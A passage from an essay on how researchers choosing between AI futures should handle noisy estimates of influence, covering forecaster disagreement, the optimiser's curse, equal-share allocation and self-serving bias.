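|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 25% (10–50%) | 3% (0.5–10%) |
| Siegmann | 56% (42–78%) | 0.4% (0.1–2%) |

The ranges show where Lifland and Siegmann each thought their estimate might end up after a few months of full-time thinking. Their estimates of the chance of success differ by a factor of about 2, and their estimates of influence by a factor of 7.5. The gap in influence is smaller in percentage points, because Lifland's 3% loss applies to a lower chance of success. He expects a loss of 0.75 points, and Siegmann expects 0.22. But each person's range for influence covers a factor of 20. They were writing together about a single scenario with fixed assumptions, which should have made agreement easier.

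Many of the choices in earlier examples depended on much smaller factors, between about 1.2 and 3. MacAskill and Taylor warned that their estimates could have come out in a different order on another day. Minimax regret doesn't solve this problem, because the payoffs in a regret table are also estimates of influence.

If Siegmann underestimates influence by a factor of 7.5 in every future, she will still rank the futures correctly. Only errors that differ between futures can change the ranking. Lifland's main reason for a low estimate was that success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which people can't control. That reason applies much more strongly to some futures than to others, so it can change the ranking.

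Better forecasts of dates would make the overall score only slightly more accurate. Suppose a researcher's estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5 for probability, 3 for influence and 1.3 for fit, and the errors are independent. The product of the three estimates is then typically off by a factor of about 3.3. If she knew the probability exactly, the factor would still be about 3.1.

### The optimiser's curse

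Choosing the future with the highest estimate adds a bias of its own, even if every estimate is honest. Suppose ten futures all have a true influence of 1, and a researcher estimates each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, but she will pick the highest, which is nearly always one of those that are too high. On average, the best of ten such estimates lies 1.54 standard deviations above the truth:

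**1 + 1.54 × 0.5 ≈ 1.77**

She will therefore believe that her work would do 77% more good than average in one of the ten futures, when all ten are the same. The overestimate grows with the number of futures she compares, from about 28% with two to about 125% with a hundred. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

Futures that people understand poorly benefit most from it. If nine of the ten estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.2 and the tenth had one of 1, the tenth future would come out on top nearly 40% of the time. A vague scenario set in 2045 can therefore win a ranking because nobody knows much about it. (It will also come last about as often, but people remember the winner.)

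The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull less reliable estimates further. If the true influences also vary between futures with a standard deviation of 0.5, half of the variance in the estimates is noise. The best-looking of the ten will then appear to have an influence of about 2.09, when the right estimate is about 1.54. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this correction leaves their order unchanged, so a single researcher who loses nothing by switching should still choose the future that looks best. But she should expect less from it, and if switching does have drawbacks, the smaller benefit may not outweigh them. If some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction can also change their order.

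### Equal shares

Investors have the same problem on a larger scale, because the standard formula for the best portfolio needs estimates of every asset's average return and of how the returns move together. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 portfolio models with the rule of dividing money equally among the assets. Across seven data sets, none of the 14 consistently beat equal shares on risk-adjusted return or on the amount of trading required. Errors in the estimates more than offset the gains from the formulas. They calculated that with 25 assets and figures typical of the American stock market, the standard formula would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares.

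Part of that result doesn't carry over to research. DeMiguel and colleagues penalized variance, but people who want to prevent a catastrophe don't have the same reason to avoid it. If returns to research were linear, a field that put everyone on the future that looked best would do no worse on average than one that split its people equally, even if the estimates were pure noise, and it would do better if the estimates contained any information.

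Diminishing returns bring the lesson back. Suppose 100 researchers can work on ten equally likely futures, with the square-root returns used earlier. One field divides its people equally, and another uses its estimates of influence to work out the best split. The results, compared with equal shares, are roughly:

| True influence | Estimates | Expected output against equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every future | Standard deviation of 0.5 | 10% lower |
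| Varies, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | Standard deviation of 0.5 | 2–3% higher |
| Varies in the same way | The same, but moved halfway to the average | 5–6% higher |
| Varies in the same way | Exact | 11% higher |

Noisy estimates are worth using if the futures differ, but a field that trusts them completely loses most of the benefit. All these differences are small compared with the loss from having everyone study one future. If the ten futures were the same, doing that would cut expected output by 68%.

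Like average regret, equal shares depend on how someone divides up the futures. Investors can usually take the list of assets as given, but people who study AI have to draw the boundaries themselves. A future with a 1% chance also shouldn't get as much effort as one with a 50% chance. A reasonable compromise is to use probability and influence to rank the futures that differ a lot, then divide effort evenly among those too close to rank.

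### Overrating one's own influence

Researchers usually have a stake in how they judge their own influence, because they build careers on a scenario and then have to tell funders why it matters. Selection makes this bias worse, because the people who work on a scenario tend to be those who rated its importance highest. A survey of them will therefore show more enthusiasm than a survey of everyone who considered the scenario.

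A modest preference can have a large effect when the estimates are noisy. If the researcher in the earlier example of ten identical futures overrates her favourite by 50%, it will rank first about 34% of the time, compared with 10% if she is impartial.

There are no good data on how much AI researchers overrate their effect on the future, but there are some on how they rate their own output. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, while METR found that the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and much of the gap could be real rather than the result of overrating, because faster individuals don't speed up a company by the same factor when they all wait for the same computers. Still, someone who concluded from a 12-fold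 rise in their output that their influence had also risen 12-fold would be badly wrong.

Lifland and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's staff overestimated how much AI sped up their coding, so they relied more on how quickly the estimates rose than on their level. If staff exaggerate by the same factor every time, the growth rate is still right. Similarly, if a researcher exaggerates her influence by the same factor in every future, it won't affect which future she picks, though it may wrongly persuade her to do research instead of something else. She should worry most about reasons for high influence that she has applied only to the future she already prefers.

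### Testing a choice

Outside estimates help most when the outsider has no stake in the answer and gives a number before hearing hers. The forecasting tournament suggests that more debate may not bring people's estimates closer, so averaging them is often more practical than arguing. If four people each estimated the ten identical futures with independent errors, the highest average would be about 1.38, compared with 1.77 for the highest estimate from one person. If half of the variance in their errors came from a shared source, such as the same METR report, the highest average would still be about 1.61.

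Ranges are more useful than single numbers if they show how far an estimate might move with more thought, as Lifland and Siegmann's did. The researcher can then change one input at a time and see which changes reverse her choice. It also helps to write down in advance what would change her mind, because that makes an awkward result harder to explain away. The scorecard of *Situational Awareness* does this for each verdict.

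A quicker test is to halve the inputs that favour the preferred option and check whether it still comes out ahead. In the first example, a researcher inside an AI company scored 1.5 for early AI and 1.2 for late AI. Halving either her influence or her fit for early AI lowers its score to 0.75, below the score for late AI, so her choice fails the test. The choice of Levin's student passes, because going straight to work is still the better option when the multiplier of 3 is halved to 1.5.

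A scenario that still leads when its estimated influence is halved isn't certain to be the better choice. If estimates of influence are typically off by a factor of 3, the true figure will be less than half of the estimate about a quarter of the time. A researcher who would have to give up a good position to move might reasonably require the new scenario to lead even when its estimated influence is divided by 3.
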